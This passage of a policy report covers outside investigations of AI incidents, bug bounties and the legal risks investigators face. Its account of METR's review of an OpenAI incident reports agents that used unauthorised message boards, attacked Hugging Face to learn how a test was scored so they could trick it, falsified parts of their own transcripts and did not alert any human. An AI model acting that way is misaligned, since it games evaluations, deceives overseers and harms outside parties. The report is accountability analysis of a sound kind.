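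These dates are reasonable for a study of the attack on Hugging Face. A study of how OpenAI lost control of its agents would have needed a longer period, because agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

### Three visits

Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR, were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them more to work with each time. The table uses figures from METR. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model reads and writes.

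| | 29–31 July | 5–6 August | 15–16 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning | About 80, later about 285 | About 285 | About 1,300 |
| Message-board entries | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Limit on use of OpenAI's model for analysis, in tokens per minute | 40 million | 180 million | 400 million |
| Estimated share of relevant agent activity in the transcripts | Unknown at the time | About 30% | Just over 90% |

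The investigators worked out how much was missing by picking 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. On the second visit, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. After the third visit, the investigators traced 93 of a new sample of 100 to a specific action and six more to a likely author.

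Any invited investigator could use this method to test whether a company has handed over only the records that suit it. The method is weaker here because OpenAI supplied both sets of records. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it, but they could not rule it out.

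The extra visits changed the findings. According to Jackson and Ford, Greenblatt wrote that the team's understanding of the incident "shifted greatly" during the last visit. The investigators learned only then that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, and they found this in about 7% of the transcripts they had. A report based on the original two-day invitation would have missed the falsification and drawn on less than a third of the relevant activity.

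METR had asked for broader data on 3 August, but said it would publish without them if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI initially preferred that option because collecting everything would take a long time. It deserves credit for changing its mind, but it could have kept to its first choice, and then the investigators could only have said that their evidence was incomplete.

OpenAI did not give the investigators the unreleased model that ran about 95% of the agents. It had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just helped to attack another company, but it meant the investigators couldn't rerun it with different instructions to see what had caused the behaviour. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset, though they spoke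 to nine of its researchers in some depth.

### Letting OpenAI's model read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so three people could not read 1,300 of them in six days. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the incident. In line with METR's policy, OpenAI paid no fee for the investigation, but it provided free use of the model, a contribution METR valued at about $400,000. OpenAI also switched off the filters that had at first interfered with analysing material about hacking.

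Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of which the investigators had no time to read. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time. It missed a large amount of data for one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

A less obvious problem was Sol's frequent acceptance of the agents' own view of what they were doing. Its summary of one episode did not make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. When the investigators had a second copy of Sol review the episode, it suggested that the first copy might have overstated the problem. METR saw no case of Sol deliberately lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

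According to Jackson and Ford, Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", after the slang for poor AI-generated material. METR defends its use of AI by saying the work would have been impossible in the time available without it, which is surely right. Repeating some of the analysis with another developer's model would have been a useful check, because a different model might not have shared Sol's biases. But OpenAI might not have wanted its transcripts to leave its systems.

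OpenAI controlled the investigators' access to the model, their data and their computing power. It was generous with computing power and, eventually, with data.

### Redactions and a footnote

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 to be published, citing its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

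METR limited the damage by stating on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR notes a removal in the text. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, though they have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

OpenAI commented on four drafts between 2 and 24 August, and its comments went beyond redactions. In response, METR made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote, METR says that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators after future incidents. These concerns "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". METR adds that it stands by its "substantive claims and conclusions".

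The worry behind the footnote goes beyond self-interest, because if a harsh report made OpenAI regret its openness, the next company might investigate in private. The American air accident investigators who examined the Boeing door panel did not have this worry, because Boeing could not refuse to cooperate. METR's candour is valuable, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been different without OpenAI's comments.

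### Two views of independence

METR says the exercise "sets an excellent precedent", and there is a good case for this. OpenAI let outsiders into a live investigation and gave them more data when they showed they needed it. The findings were also unflattering. Of the 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. Only three to six agents in the whole dataset considered alerting a human, and none did.

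The investigators also corrected the public account. OpenAI had first said that the agents went to Hugging Face to find the test's answers. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI says METR and Redwood's assessment informed its own analysis.

Jackson and Ford also credit OpenAI with bringing in respected researchers. But they object that a company with "personal, institutional and financial incentives" decided who would investigate and what the investigators could see, and will decide what to do about the findings. Other critics say the investigation was not independent at all, because OpenAI could edit the report and can choose whether to invite METR again.

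The same objection applies to METR's work with other companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it gave METR. Professional standards may not solve this. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises independence rules drawn up by a group of evaluators, partly because the rules can't stop a company from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators also face attacks over their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement.

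The disagreement is partly about what to compare the investigation with. The investigation was much better than having only OpenAI's account, and much weaker than what an accident investigator with legal powers could have done. METR seems to have been free to reach its own conclusions, but it could not freely choose its questions or evidence, and it did not have full control over what it published. Cotra, one of the three investigators, appears to agree with the critics about the remedy, since she wrote afterwards that the world shouldn't have to rely on companies to bring in investigators voluntarily.

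A precedent also helps only if other companies follow it, and they have an incentive not to. Arnold and Llerena warn that under a voluntary system, companies that disclose an incident attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. LAION attracted similar scrutiny after publishing its training data.

Companies have continued to invite evaluators in. In October 2026 METR published a review of OpenAI's internal monitoring that found gaps, and OpenAI then widened its monitoring. Anthropic promised a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

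Evaluators who work inside a company would see more than visitors who have six days, but they might find it harder to criticise people they work with every day. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with extensive access and a larger number of outside auditors with more independence but less access. Anthropic compares its plan to bank supervision, in which officials sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The comparison is weak on the most important point, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

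### Does it help to belong to the state?

Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body, but like METR, it gets access only if the company agrees. If OpenAI had refused to let it examine the July incident, the institute would have had no power to compel it.

Being part of the state still helps the institute. It has public funding, so losing a company's goodwill would hurt it less than it would hurt a small non-profit. A company that shuts it out also risks annoying ministers who could propose a law, so refusing the institute is probably riskier than refusing METR.

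Despite these advantages, the institute's researchers reportedly receive no information about how the top models are trained. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded much the same information. Companies seem willing to let trusted outsiders from charities or governments study what a model does, but much less willing to explain how they made it.

When an investigator needs to compel information, having legal power therefore matters more than being part of the state, but that power has to cover the activity being investigated. The EU AI Office's powers began about three weeks after the attack, and even if they had begun sooner, the AI Act's exemption for tests before release would probably have hindered an investigation. An investigator with legal powers over released products could still have depended on an invitation to study this incident.

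A public inspector with legal power would have faced the same volume of transcripts, and would probably also have needed AI to read them. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing on one incident in six days, equal to 4% of the maximum Congress gave the American testing centre for all of fiscal 2026.

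## What do bug bounties find, and what do they leave out?

METR could examine OpenAI's agents only because OpenAI invited it. With a bug bounty, a company invites far more people. Anyone who accepts the rules can look for flaws and claim a reward without first negotiating access. But the company decides which flaws to pay for and controls most of what happens after someone reports one.

### From report to publication

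The rules that Anthropic published in May 2026 for its public bounty, which covers its infrastructure and code, show who controls each step.

1. Submission: the researcher chooses what to look for and when to report it, but must include a working demonstration of the flaw.
2. Triage, which means checking whether a report is genuine and how serious it is: Anthropic replies within three business days and decides "at our sole discretion" whether a vulnerability exists.
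3. Fix: Anthropic promises to act promptly "to the extent feasible", without a deadline.
4. Payment: Anthropic decides. If several people report the same flaw, it pays only the first, and several flaws with one underlying cause earn one reward.
5. Disclosure: the researcher may not tell the public or a third party that the flaw exists until Anthropic has confirmed in writing.

Keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed makes sense, because attackers also read security news. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. But a researcher who publishes early could lose the protection of the company's promise not to sue.

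Other projects are more open. The volunteers and professionals who maintain curl, a free tool that transfers data in phones, cars and servers, now keep a report private at first only if the flaw is serious. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), written by curl's founder, who is still a lead developer, explains that they agree on a flaw's severity with the person who reported it. After fixing the flaw, they publish the whole exchange, so outsiders can judge how they handled the report.

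### What four companies pay for

AI companies distinguish between security flaws, which let people do things without permission, and content problems, where a model produces something false, biased or harmful. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety rules, fall somewhere between the two. The table compares six programmes.

| Programme | Pays for | Excludes | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
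| OpenAI safety bounty, from March 2026 | Hijacked AI agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of company information, evasion of account bans | Jailbreaks and most other content problems | $7,500 |
| OpenAI biology bounty, April to June 2026, by application | A single prompt that defeats the safeguards on five biology questions | Everything else | $25,000 |
| Anthropic public bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, false answers | No maximum in the rules |
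| Anthropic model safety bounty, 2025, by invitation | Jailbreaks that work on a wide range of dangerous questions | Everything else | $25,000 |
| Google AI bounty, from October 2025 | Unauthorised actions, theft of data or models, help with phishing | Jailbreaks and other content problems | $30,000 |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty | Security flaws that affect other users | Content problems, flaws in OpenAI's models | $30,000, or more at Microsoft's discretion |

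OpenAI (2026) created its safety bounty for risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports the top reward, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the terms of the biology bounty. Plushcap's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* summarises Anthropic's invitation-only programme. Google usually pays at most $20,000, but a bonus for an especially good report can raise that to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

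OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks, but only from people they have selected and only on the subjects they consider most dangerous, such as biological weapons.

The rewards also favour traditional security work. A researcher can earn $30,000 under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* for a critical flaw that lets an attacker run code, but no more than $8,000 for manipulating the AI model's output. Google paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products in about two years, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. That is roughly $215,000 a year, about 2% of the $11.8 million Google paid for all bounties in a single year, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update*. OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 issues between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty to Catch AI Abuse*.

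### The company decides what counts as a flaw

Most of the harms that campaigners, reporters and academics have found would earn nothing under these rules. The teddy bear Kumma explained how to light a match, which is the kind of easily found information that OpenAI excludes. The photo software that misclassified a third of darker-skinned women had no security flaw. Meta's rules allowed its chatbots to flirt with children, so the chatbots that did so were working as approved.

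Companies have a reasonable argument for these exclusions. Almost anyone can get a chatbot to produce something objectionable, and engineers can't repair a model one answer at a time. Bounties work best for flaws that a researcher can reproduce and the company can fix, whereas bias is usually a pattern across thousands of answers. Google (2023) also excluded harmful uses of its AI that were already possible with other tools, because fixing the product would not have prevented them.

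Researchers can still report content problems to Anthropic, which has an email address for jailbreaks, and to Microsoft, which accepts reports of "AI derived harm". But neither company promises to pay for these reports or publish what it does about them, so researchers have less reason to send them and the public can't check the response. The companies' reasons for excluding content problems from a security bounty don't explain why they have no equivalent programme for content problems.

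### Twitter's bias bounty

In 2021, Twitter tried paying for reports of bias. According to its own account, reposted by Machine Learning Times, in May it had published an analysis showing that its photo-cropping algorithm treated some people unfairly, and had begun showing photos uncropped on phones. It then asked outsiders to look for harms its staff had missed.

Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) gave participants the model and the cropping code, which is much more than black-box access. They had one week to submit an entry. The four judges included Peiter Zatko, then Twitter's head of security. The prizes totaled $7,000, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021).

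The winning entry showed that the algorithm favoured faces that were slim, young and light- or warm-skinned. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* reports that other entries found it disadvantaged people with white or grey hair and favoured English over Arabic script. Twitter presented these results publicly at DEF CON, a hacking conference. This was an impressive range of findings for so little money. But Twitter had begun phasing out the cropping before the contest, so the case doesn't show whether a bias bounty would lead a company to abandon a feature.

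Twitter never made the contest permanent. It warned participants that it would reject bias reports sent to its regular security bounty, and the team that ran the contest lost their jobs after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022.

Other organisations took up the idea. Bias Buccaneers ran a bounty with support from Microsoft, Twitter and others, according to OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public-sector innovation. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit co-founded by Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's contest, planned ten bias bounties with support from Google.org. The first offered $10,000 in prizes for models that predict which prompts would draw a false or biased answer. That could advance research, but it does not pay people to find bias in a company's product. None of the four companies in the table lists bias among the flaws it pays for.

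### Flaws that affect several companies

A flaw in one company's product may also exist in another's. Some jailbreaks written for one company's model work on others, so a researcher who tells only that company leaves the rest exposed. Companies also build products on each other's models. Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in the OpenAI model underneath Copilot to OpenAI, but an outsider often can't tell whether a fault lies in that model or in Microsoft's own software.

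Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). It has three parts:

- Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct, so that companies could reproduce and sort reports more easily.
- Developers would accept reports of a much wider range of flaws than their security bounties cover, and would protect good-faith researchers from legal action.
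- Shared infrastructure would pass each report to every company that the flaw might affect, including those that build on the model.

The proposal borrows from software security, where coordinators already help researchers warn several manufacturers about a shared fault before anyone publishes it. In July 2023, many AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief that Longpre co-wrote, found their progress uneven.

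Anthropic's current rules let researchers report similar flaws to other companies, but researchers may not tell those companies that Anthropic has the flaw until Anthropic agrees. Each company therefore has to work out for itself how widespread the problem is. A coordinator shared by the companies could see its full extent.

One practical objection is that a central store of unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers, so the coordinator would need excellent security. Another is that accepting more kinds of flaw and copying each report to several companies would create a lot of extra work, when many maintainers already can't keep up with the reports they get.

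### When AI writes the reports

Writing a false bug report used to take some effort. A language model can now produce a long, convincing one in minutes, while a person may still need days to check it. If there is a reward, it can be profitable to send many weak reports in the hope that one succeeds.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, tried making bug reporters declare their use of AI. According to LWN, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. The project also tried bans, which people evaded by opening new accounts, and public shaming, which helped a little. It closed its bug bounty on 1 February 2026.

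The junk reports soon stopped, but the total number stayed high. In March, curl returned to HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes and disclosure channels for others. By April, curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se. The team still has to examine five or six other reports for every real vulnerability, and it can't safely ignore any of them.

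Ending the rewards probably discouraged some people from guessing. But HackerOne dates the surge in AI-driven reports to February 2026, when more capable models came out, so better tools may explain much of the improvement. Google's experience suggests that money matters too. On 1 October, the company stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty because the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

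Good reports can also overwhelm a small team. The curl project refused all vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August. Since 26 October it has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public, hoping that more people will help assess and fix them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) says the project "must act to survive", but concedes that the change gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws.

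AI companies are now sending maintainers reports of their own. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes how a free Anthropic service that curl had joined sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email on 5 November. By 14 November, the maintainers considered five of them real vulnerabilities and almost all the rest ordinary bugs, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*. But Anthropic had also recently found a high-severity flaw in curl, a kind that had become very rare.

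Finding flaws is therefore no longer the main difficulty for projects like curl. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, spent 80% of its payouts on finding flaws in widely used software and 20% on fixing them. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that the program stopped taking submissions in spring 2026 and that HackerOne said this balance had to change. Companies that sell AI can afford more staff than curl, but they will also need people who can fix the flaws the tools find.

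### The case for bounties

HackerOne's figures show that a well-funded programme can cope with the volume. Lee (2026) writes in *Navigating the AI Wave* that HackerOne received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The company now checks researchers' identities before they can submit to a bounty, and software handles nearly half of all reports, mostly by closing obvious duplicates and spam. In October, HackerOne validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours. Ofcom's investigation of X, by contrast, had produced no finding after 275 days. Confirming a software flaw is much easier than proving that a company broke the law, but a user whose data is exposed benefits more from a quick repair than from a much later ruling.

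Bounties are also cheap for what they produce. Microsoft paid over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports across all its products in the year to June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. That is about $7,900 per report. The figure excludes the wages of the staff who check and fix the flaws, and the unpaid work of people who search for weeks and find nothing. Even so, few inspectorates could produce reports as cheaply.

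The money went to 562 people in 64 countries. No government could easily hire such a group, and Britain's AI Security Institute already struggles to compete with industry pay. A bounty lets a specialist contribute for a weekend without changing jobs, moving country or accepting a civil service salary.

A bounty can help verify a company's claims. A winner of the $25,000 prize in OpenAI's biology bounty would have shown that the model's safeguards could fail completely. An unclaimed prize is much weaker evidence that the safeguards work. OpenAI chose who could take part, and to judge the result, outsiders would need to know how many people tried, how skilled they were and how long they spent.

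## What legal risks do independent investigators run?

A company that runs a bug bounty promises not to sue people who report flaws through it, provided they follow its rules. Most campaigners, reporters and academics who have tested AI systems had no such promise. American courts have usually sided with investigators like them. But a company can close an investigator's account without going to court, and even a group that wins a lawsuit may spend years and millions of dollars on it.

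### Terms of service

People normally have to accept a chatbot's terms of service before they can use it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) compared the policies of seven AI companies and found that the leading companies' terms prohibited tests for most sensitive flaws. A researcher who tries to make a model produce hate speech or abusive images breaks the contract, even if the aim is to report the result.

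The most likely penalty is an account ban. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen without warning or explanation while he was investigating what he called its "visual plagiarism problem". Southen is a co-author of the paper. Only three of the seven companies the paper examined appeared to have an appeals process.

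Some researchers responded by choosing less sensitive subjects or sharing their findings only with people they knew. The evidence comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues, so it doesn't show how common such caution is, and it leaves out anyone the terms deterred completely.

A company can also sue for breach of contract. The risk is greatest for investigators who scrape (automatically copy) web pages. In 2022 a court found that the data company hiQ Labs had broken LinkedIn's terms by scraping, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. Two years later, Courthouse News reported that another judge had dismissed X's contract claim against Bright Data, which sells scraping tools. The judge reasoned that X couldn't use a contract to control the copying of public posts that belonged to its users. The two courts reached different results, and neither hiQ nor Bright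 Data was a researcher working in the public interest.

### Anti-hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime in the United States to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. It also lets companies sue. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether breaking a website's terms was a crime under the act.

Christian Sandvig and other academics wanted to create fictitious job seekers to test whether hiring websites discriminated by race or sex. The websites banned false accounts, so the researchers sued the government in 2016 to establish that they wouldn't be committing a crime. In March 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a public website's terms does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's decision.

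The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The court held, by six votes to three, that people exceed authorized access only if they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not if they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. It did not decide whether a contract can put parts of a computer off limits or only a technical barrier can.

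This probably protects most black-box audits, because a paying customer who asks a chatbot forbidden questions is using a service open to them. A researcher who returns under a new name after a ban faces more legal risk. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that a company broke the act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it in writing to stop.

The Justice Department reduced the criminal risk further in May 2022, when it told federal prosecutors not to charge "good-faith security research". It added that fictitious accounts on hiring websites were not enough to justify charges, which covers Sandvig's study. But the policy defines good faith as testing for a security flaw, so an audit for racial bias or bad medical advice may not qualify. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research",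 according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing, and the department can withdraw it.

### Copyright law

Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids bypassing the technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. AI researchers applied for one with support from the Justice Department's computer crime section, but the Librarian refused it in October 2024.

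The reason for the refusal was fairly good news for researchers. The Copyright Office thought that three common techniques did not bypass a lock in the first place, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, whose Hacking Policy Council had asked for this clarification:

- using jailbreaks
- opening a new account after a ban
- getting around limits on how quickly a user can send requests

A researcher threatened with a lawsuit under section 1201 can cite this opinion, but an exemption would have been safer. The opinion covers only these techniques, so someone who breaks encryption to study a model for bias probably still violates section 1201. It also doesn't affect other laws, so opening a new account after a ban may be acceptable under section 1201 and still be risky under the anti-hacking act.

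### Illegal images

Making a sexual image of a child is a crime in many countries, and an AI company's permission can't change that. CCDH and AI Forensics could study images that Grok had already posted. But to test a safeguard, an investigator has to request an image that it should block, and if the safeguard fails, the investigator has created illegal material. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly making such a request can itself be illegal, whatever the motive. They recommend that governments provide a legal exception.

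In November 2025, Britain proposed a legal exemption for testing whether AI models can produce child sexual abuse images. An amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these tests. This sensibly limits the number of people who handle the material, but it leaves the choice of testers to the government. A newspaper that ran such tests without authorisation to check a company's claims would still be breaking the law.

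### X's lawsuits over published research

A company can sue for defamation if a report about it is false and damaging. In the United States, a company as prominent as X would normally have to prove that the publisher knew the report was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. That is hard to prove, so companies have an incentive to bring a different claim.

X sued CCDH in July 2023, accusing it of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers (Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*). X claimed that CCDH had broken X's terms by scraping posts, and had broken the anti-hacking act by using someone else's login to a social media monitoring service. X did not allege defamation.

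Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's lawsuit in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". Courthouse News reported that he found X wanted damages for harm to its reputation without the burden of a defamation claim. He also applied California's law against lawsuits that aim to suppress speech, which lets judges dismiss them early.

X appealed. The court heard arguments on 30 September 2026 and had not yet decided, according to *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, a case page from the Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University that supports CCDH. The decision matters to anyone who scrapes, because if X wins, other companies could use their terms of service to punish true criticism. In its brief, the digital rights group EFF (2024) asked the court to go further than Breyer and hold that companies can't enforce scraping bans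 against research in the public interest.

X has changed its contract in ways that might help it in future lawsuits. Since November 2024, its terms have set damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone views or collects in a day beyond the permitted number. Because the amount is fixed, X would not have to prove a loss, which was the weak point in its case against CCDH. The terms also require disputes to be heard in Texas courts.

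In November 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the American media, reported that X had placed major companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. X sued in Texas, alleging that Media Matters had manufactured the result by using an account that followed only extremists and big brands and refreshing the page until the advertisements appeared. Testers of AI toys could face a similar accusation, since they also push a product until it fails. Investigators can reduce this risk by publishing their method with the result and by not claiming that a typical user would see the same thing.

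The judge in X's lawsuit against Media Matters refused to move the case to California. In April 2026, 29 months after X sued, he ordered Media Matters to hand over employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*, 2026). X has also sued in Ireland and Singapore, where the defendant generally has to prove that a damaging statement is true. An American appeals court allowed those cases to continue in December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters*, 2025). By then, Media Matters said it had spent millions of dollars fighting X.

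On the day X sued, the attorney general of Texas also opened an investigation of the same report under a consumer protection law, according to Media Matters, and a federal appeals court later ruled against him. The FTC began its own investigation, which it presented as a competition matter. A judge blocked it in August 2025 after finding signs of "retaliatory animus", according to Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC’s Politically Motivated Attack* (2025), but the litigation was still going on in May 2026. The FTC also used its powers to question Meta about its chatbots after the Reuters leak, so the same regulator can act on one watchdog's findings and investigate another for publishing its own.

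### Facebook and the browser extensions

Facebook stopped two research projects in the summer of 2021 without suing anyone. In both, volunteers installed a browser extension that sent researchers copies of some of what the volunteers saw.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, used its browser extension to study how Instagram's algorithm ranks pictures, and reported that it seemed to favour people who showed more skin. Facebook, which owns Instagram, told the group in May 2021 that the project broke its terms and European privacy law, and that it might have to take "more formal" steps. AlgorithmWatch concluded that it could not risk a legal fight with a company of that size, and closed the project in July. Facebook denied that it had threatened to sue.

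The Ad Observatory at New York University collected political advertisements to find out whom advertisers were targeting. In October 2020, Facebook demanded that the project stop. The following August, it disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to other Facebook data they used for research. Facebook said it had to protect its users' privacy under a settlement with the FTC. Two days later, an FTC official replied that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

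Facebook had a real privacy concern. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic's app had collected the data of millions of people whose friends had used it, and Facebook faced serious consequences for allowing that. But a company could address this danger by checking what each extension collects, without banning all of them.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was suing to stop it from becoming a more conventional company. In that case, OpenAI sent subpoenas, legally enforceable demands for evidence, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. One was Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws. A sheriff's deputy delivered papers to the home of its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Another was the Midas Project, a very small group that monitors AI companies.

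OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether Musk was coordinating them. Both groups said Musk did not fund them. It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask who was behind a brief in its own case, but that doesn't explain why it also asked Encode for its communications about SB 53, the California safety bill, or why it questioned groups that weren't involved in the lawsuit.

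Anyone who receives a subpoena has to find a lawyer and search through old messages, even though a subpoena doesn't accuse them of anything. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said that insurers refused to cover the organization after it was subpoenaed. For a small group, being unable to get insurance may do more damage than the subpoena.

### Visa bans

The US government has gone further than any company. In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would refuse visas to foreigners it considers responsible for censoring Americans. In December it told consular staff to examine some applicants' work histories for fact-checking, content moderation, and trust and safety (the industry's term for protecting users from abuse). *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) describes what happened next.

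On 5 December the European Commission fined X about $140 million for breaking transparency rules. On 23 December Secretary of State Marco Rubio barred five people from the United States, saying they had led efforts to "coerce" American platforms into suppressing opinions they disliked. They were Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that rated news sites; Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German charity that helps victims of online abuse; and Imran Ahmed, the British head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH).

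Ahmed was the most exposed because he already lived in Washington as a permanent resident. Rubio had declared him deportable on 19 December, a month before CCDH published its estimate of Grok's sexualised images. The estimate therefore can't have been the reason, although Ahmed now says it is an example of the work he is being punished for.

In July 2026 a court in Washington suspended the policy, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment by penalising people for their point of view. The two sides are still arguing about the scope of that order (Knight Institute, *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, 2026). But on 8 September a judge in New York dismissed Ahmed's lawsuit. She wrote that he "very well may have valid causes of action" but that a recent appeals decision prevented her from hearing them (Singh and Raymond, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation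 activist against deporting him*, 2026). She left his protection from detention in place for five business days so that he could appeal, and he asked for more time (Center for Countering Digital Hate, *We will not be silenced*, 2026).

The policy affected many more than five people. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which brought the Washington case, has about 500 members in 47 countries. It told the court that some members who were not US citizens had narrowed their research, stopped speaking in public or made plans to leave. The coalition also suspended its in-person events in the United States.

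### Winning in court and paying anyway

| Action | Legal result | Cost to the investigators |
|---|---|---|
| X's lawsuit against CCDH | Dismissed in 2024; appeal undecided | More than three years of litigation |
| X's lawsuits against Media Matters | No final result known | Millions of dollars; order to disclose employees' names |
| Texas and FTC investigations of Media Matters | Courts ruled against both | Two more cases to fight |
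| Facebook's warning to AlgorithmWatch | Never went to court | Project closed |
| Facebook's ban on the NYU researchers | Never went to court | Lost accounts and data |
| OpenAI's subpoenas | Part of OpenAI's case with Musk | Legal work; one group reported losing insurance |
| US visa policy | Suspended in July 2026; Ahmed's own case dismissed | Narrower research, cancelled events, risk of deportation |

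No company in the table is known to have won a final judgment against an investigator, but every action burdened its target. The cheapest action, a few conversations and letters, was among the most effective because it ended AlgorithmWatch's project. CCDH, by contrast, went on to publish the best-known estimate of Grok's images after X sued it. Size may explain part of the difference, because a group with more money and lawyers can afford to defy a threat that may be empty.

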